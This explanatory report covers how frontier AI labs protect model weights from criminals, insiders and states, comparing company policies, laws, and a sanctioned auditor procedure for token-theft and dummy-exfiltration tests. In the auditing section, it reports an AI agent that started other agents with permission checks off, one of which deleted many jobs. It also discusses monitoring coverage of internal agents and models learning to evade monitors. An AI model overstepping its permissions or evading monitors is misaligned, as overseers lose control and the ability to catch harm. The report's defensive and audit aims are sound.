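A criminal group usually wants money and can choose an easier victim, so basic protection helps a lot. But staff devices are only one way in. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with stolen credentials. Outside suppliers were involved in 48% of breaches. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the median fix took 43 days. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical updates to production systems. To protect against criminals, this laboratory should speed up its critical updates and check its suppliers before it builds a guarded room.

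Infection rates and most device controls don't matter when the threat is an insider. In the formula, p becomes the chance that a given employee turns dishonest, and reducing n still helps. Verizon classes only 3% of breaches as misuse of legitimate access, but that figure leaves out thefts that companies never notice, and an insider already has access that an outsider would have to gain. Money for this threat is best spent on the interface, the data cap and approval for full copies.

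Colleagues can also help. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of stealing data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. It also explains that a foreign service can pose as someone else, such as a campaigner when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. The 40 people with weight access should be told in person about this tactic and whom to call if an approach seems odd.

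A leading state chooses its target and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of compromising one of the 40 devices, the same formula, with attempts in place of devices, gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 serious operations a year. The laboratory should therefore set P at 100% and ask what an intruder on a dedicated device could still do. This assumption justifies the guarded room, a limit on output built into the hardware, and the four independent layers RAND wants at SL4. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about spies obtaining insights through people, which better laptops do little to prevent.

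RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for work that takes years. A laboratory that expects a state to attack it soon should start designing the guarded room while it is still handing out security keys.

### Where a small budget should go first

If the laboratory can afford only part of this, a sensible order is:

1. Remove the 250 unused permissions. This takes days, costs almost nothing and lowers P from 87% to 53%. Anyone who turns out to need access can ask for it again, with an expiry date.
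2. Make every company login require a managed device and a security key, including the password manager, the single sign-on admin page and contractors' accounts. Use device-bound sessions wherever the service supports them.
3. Log every read of the weights, cap the data leaving the cluster, and give named people the authority to cut off an account at night. A written response plan belongs here. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident-response plans third for cost-effectiveness, though they were ranking priorities for the whole field.
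4. Introduce a waiting period for new packages and block uploads to personal accounts.
5. Buy dedicated devices for the 40, starting with the administrators who can grant access to everybody else.
6. Build the interface in stages. A function that sends a prompt and returns text is fairly simple, and it may be enough for many of the 110 people whose tools now open whole checkpoints.

The interface does more than the dedicated devices, but it comes last because of the engineering work it requires. A laboratory that can spare ten engineers should start on it immediately.

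Smaller improvements to every laptop can wait. OpenText says that companies that added filtering of internet name lookups to their security software had 7.6% fewer infections. If filtering caused all of that difference, it would lower P for the original 400 people only from 87% to 84%. Home routers for all 2,000 staff and a general return to the office can also wait. Screen recording should stay off the list unless the laboratory has a specific suspicion about a particular person.

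## Checking whether a laboratory's controls work

A laboratory can choose sensible controls and still miss some of its machines, as OpenAI did when it introduced its package settings in stages. An outsider could not have found that gap. Customers, journalists and most officials can read a company's safety policy, incident statements and court filings, which show what it intends to do and which failures it has admitted. Counting the accounts that open the weights, or testing whether a stolen session token works, requires access to the company's systems.

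A company may not know that one of its controls is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An alarm on weight storage could fail in the same way, and a security team that saw no alerts would have no reason to check it.

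### What the companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. In an earlier version, METR found that every policy it examined committed the developer to protecting model weights against more capable thieves as the models became more dangerous. The policies differ in which thieves they name and how firm the commitments are.

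Anthropic is the most specific about attackers and devices. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) names the attackers that the company's protections do and do not cover, and says that only approved software can run on employee devices.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, took effect in April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the update raised the standard for models that people could misuse from RAND's SL2 to a new "Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

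OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties security to what a model can do. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) cover security much more briefly. California law now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so Meta and xAI may have newer versions.

| Company | Attackers it claims to stop | What it leaves out or open | Staff devices and remote work |
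|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies | States that target it, about ten very capable non-state groups, and insiders with weight access | Managed devices, approved software and approved networks, but no rule on where staff work |
| Google DeepMind | Those covered by SL2, plus insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for misuse risks | Google may judge a different level of security adequate | Indirect, since RAND's SL2 restricts remote work |
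| OpenAI | No fixed class of attacker | Security for models at its "Critical" level | Device checks for staff with sensitive access |
| Meta | No fixed class of attacker | Protection only as far as "commercially practicable" for its riskiest models | No specific rule; access limited to a small group |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | States | No specific rule |

Google's exception allows it to accept a lower level of security if that level matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar abilities. If every laboratory protected its weights poorly, each could call its own protection adequate by comparing it with the others'.

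OpenAI's policy has a different gap. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, "High" abilities in biology, hacking or AI research trigger security controls. But OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to "Critical" abilities, according to the commentary. Its models have since reached the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company tightened network access and permissions in its research systems, paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework.

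An outside commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), which is not meant to stop state attackers. That fits what Anthropic says about itself. Nobody can confirm an SL3 rating from published documents, however, because a single forgotten login portal could put a company below that level.

### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

Critics could check Anthropic's promise against the facts because it was specific. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminals, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

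The same version widened an exception. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as an insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. A new researcher who can request a checkpoint for an afternoon counts as a sophisticated insider. The exception therefore covers the employees best placed to steal the weights, which a reader could easily miss because "employees" appears in the list of attackers in scope.

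Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log, which is reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 was meant to keep large numbers of people from making weapons with a model that has no safeguards. Anthropic thought people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the risk. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a single employee could give everybody the model by posting its files online.

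In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams. Anthropic had made no exception for its suppliers, including the cloud companies that run Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so Habryka infers that the weights are in many of their ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to extract the weights, and a competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine could probably copy them from its memory.

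Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. He later said that the May exception for insiders dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He argued that "insider" naturally includes anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners.

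Habryka answered that under this reading perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people were insiders, when readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought few people at the cloud companies had authorised access. He later said that cloud staff who can touch the machines but are not authorised to access the weights were still in scope, and that he had the impression Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the assessment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details.

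Habryka has the stronger argument about wording. Few readers would take "insider" to include an executive at Amazon, and Karnofsky himself said he would push for a clearer text. But Habryka did not show that anybody could extract the weights. That depends on hardware protection, contracts and monitoring that Anthropic has not described, so an auditor would have to settle it. Even Habryka considered the theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three cloud companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

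The February 2026 risk report repeats the definition of sophisticated insiders but does not specify whether it covers a supplier's staff. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had by then stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

The current policy would be much harder to break because Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has almost no meaningful commitments left if it only has to make a good argument and judges that argument itself. Anthropic must still keep its practice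 in line with what its risk reports describe, or track and report noteworthy departures, and an auditor can check whether it does.

### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Both laws leave much of the detail to the developer.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify any particular practice or require a security audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include materially false or misleading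 statements about whether the company follows its framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy stole a laboratory's best model and no one was hurt, the laboratory might have nothing to report under this part of the law.

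The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. The code then lists measures, several of which bear directly on staff devices:

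- a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights
- alerts when somebody copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing devices and accounts
- a review every six months of who and what can access the weights
- background checks, and regular exercises in which testers attack the company's defences

A company may use other measures that achieve the same goals. It must also send the EU's AI Office an initial report of any serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The code is therefore much more useful to an auditor than SB 53, although most of what a company tells the AI Office stays confidential.

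OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy. Anyone checking a laboratory should ask for these documents too, since they may name attackers that the better-known policy leaves out.

### An auditor's procedure

The example laboratory from the previous section has 2,000 staff, 40 of whom have dedicated devices for opening the weights. To test the laboratory's controls, its auditor needs written permission, a lawyer's approval and a contact who can stop the test at any time. The people who watch for attacks should not know when the test will happen. The auditor should set the pass marks beforehand, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

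1. Check devices against the written policy. The auditor picks 60 laptops at random and looks at their updates, encryption, approved programs and package settings. If 5% of all laptops broke the rules, a sample of 60 would miss the problem only about 5% of the time. But if just two of the 2,000 were unprotected, the sample would include one of them only 6% of the time. The auditor should therefore also compare the list of managed devices with the server logs, which show every machine that connected. One unmanaged machine in those logs is a failure, and so is one faulty device among the 40. For ordinary laptops, more than one faulty machine in the sample is a reasonable limit.

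2. Count who can read the weights. The auditor repeats the count from the previous section, starting from the storage system's own records instead of the laboratory's list. The laboratory fails if the total is higher than the number it has given its board or regulator, or if nobody can explain why an account is on the list.

3. List the exceptions. Each one needs an owner, a reason and an end date. The auditor then looks for exceptions that nobody recorded, such as an old login portal. In one case described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, old instructions led an AI agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and only the deletion revealed what had happened. An expired exception still in use is a failure. An exception that the auditor finds before the laboratory does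 is a worse one.

4. Use a stolen token, then a simulated infection. An employee who has agreed to take part logs in normally. The auditor copies her browser token and her command-line credentials to another computer and tries the company chat, the code and the weight storage, first from an unfamiliar network and then through her home connection. If the laboratory says it binds tokens to devices, the test fails as soon as a copied token opens anything after its few minutes of life. Next, the auditor runs a harmless program on her work laptop that acts through her live session. It tries to read a planted password file, submit a small job and request a checkpoint. It should touch nothing private and no other device in her home. Reaching the weights without another person's approval is a failure even if every stolen token was useless.

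5. Time the response. The clock starts with the program's first action. The auditor records when an alert appears, when a person reads it and when somebody cuts off the account. CyberScoop describes an attack in which intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An account that still works after three hours is therefore a sensible definition of failure, including at four on a Sunday morning. One success proves little. A team that catches half of all intrusions will pass a single test half the time, but it will pass five in a row only 3% of the time.

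6. Try to move dummy weights out. The auditor fills 2 terabytes with random numbers, gives the files the same format, labels and permissions as a real checkpoint, and tries to send them to a rented server. One attempt should run as fast as the network allows. Others should split the files among several accounts, or copy them to another customer's storage at the same cloud provider. A slow attempt, at 10 gigabytes a day, can stop after a week. By then the monitoring system should have added up all 70 gigabytes and raised an alarm. The laboratory fails if it misses the slow transfer, or if more data gets out than its own limit allows.

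In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for similar tests, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to hire outside testers to simulate insider attacks and poisoned software, and to leave fake model weights in its systems as bait. Bait is worth keeping in place permanently because nobody has a legitimate reason to open the files, so nearly every alert is real. Anthropic calls these plans non-binding and has not published results from such tests.

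The auditor also has to ask how much activity the monitoring covers, because a good detection rate in tests means little if most activity is never checked. In August 2026, Anthropic's systems checked a quarter of the significant actions that its common internal coding agents took, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools, so a single bad action in that second group had a 1 in 500 chance of being checked.

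How much a laboratory can conclude from passing a test depends on who attacked. One tester working for three weeks has about the resources of RAND's SL2 attacker, so passing such a test is very weak evidence that the controls would stop a state. Short tests can still find weaknesses. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

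Existing outside reviews do not replace this procedure. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review explicitly does not judge the results. A reviewer could confirm that a risk report appeared on time without examining any laptops. The policy also provides for outside experts to read unredacted risk reports, but it asks for expertise in testing AI models, while this procedure requires expertise in breaking into networks. Anthropic's oversight trust can request such an expert review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report when it came out.

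### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Laboratories have good reasons to withhold some of this. An attacker who knows an alarm's threshold can stay below it, and one who knows about an unrepaired flaw can exploit it. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public August report so that they would not appear in search engines or in the training data of future models, which might learn to evade the monitors.

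But secrecy can also leave a promise with little content. Anthropic's February report listed ten controls on weights and marked a redaction in one, approval by a second person. In August, the company removed caveats from six of the ten without saying which. Readers know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not whether it is a minor technical detail or an exemption for half the staff.

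Disclosing some controls does more harm than disclosing others. A physical security key or a cable with limited data capacity works just as well when the attacker knows about it, but alarms and bait files work partly because the attacker doesn't know about them. A laboratory can therefore publish the controls it uses to block attacks and keep the ones it uses to detect them secret.

The reasons for publishing totals from insider investigations also apply to publishing the number of people who can read the weights, the date of the last outside attack test, the share of devices that met the policy, and the median time to cut off a compromised account. A company that refuses to give even a range for these figures may be doing so more to protect its reputation than to protect the weights.

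An independent reviewer can read the details that a laboratory withholds from the public. Anthropic gave METR the full text of a pilot risk report and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Since July 2026, Anthropic has also had to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. The previous rule covered all staff with ordinary clearance, so the new one is a narrower check, but it also reduces the number of people who could leak the details.

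Disclosure can help competitors find their own faults. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says that one of Anthropic's test incidents went undetected for about three months in 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident. Anthropic might have taken longer to look if OpenAI had not disclosed its failure.

Companies still get bad publicity for every failure they admit, while a laboratory that runs no tests finds no failures to report. Anthropic (2026) itself argues that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. A customer or regulator comparing laboratories should therefore ask each one for results from the same tests instead of counting the incidents it has disclosed.
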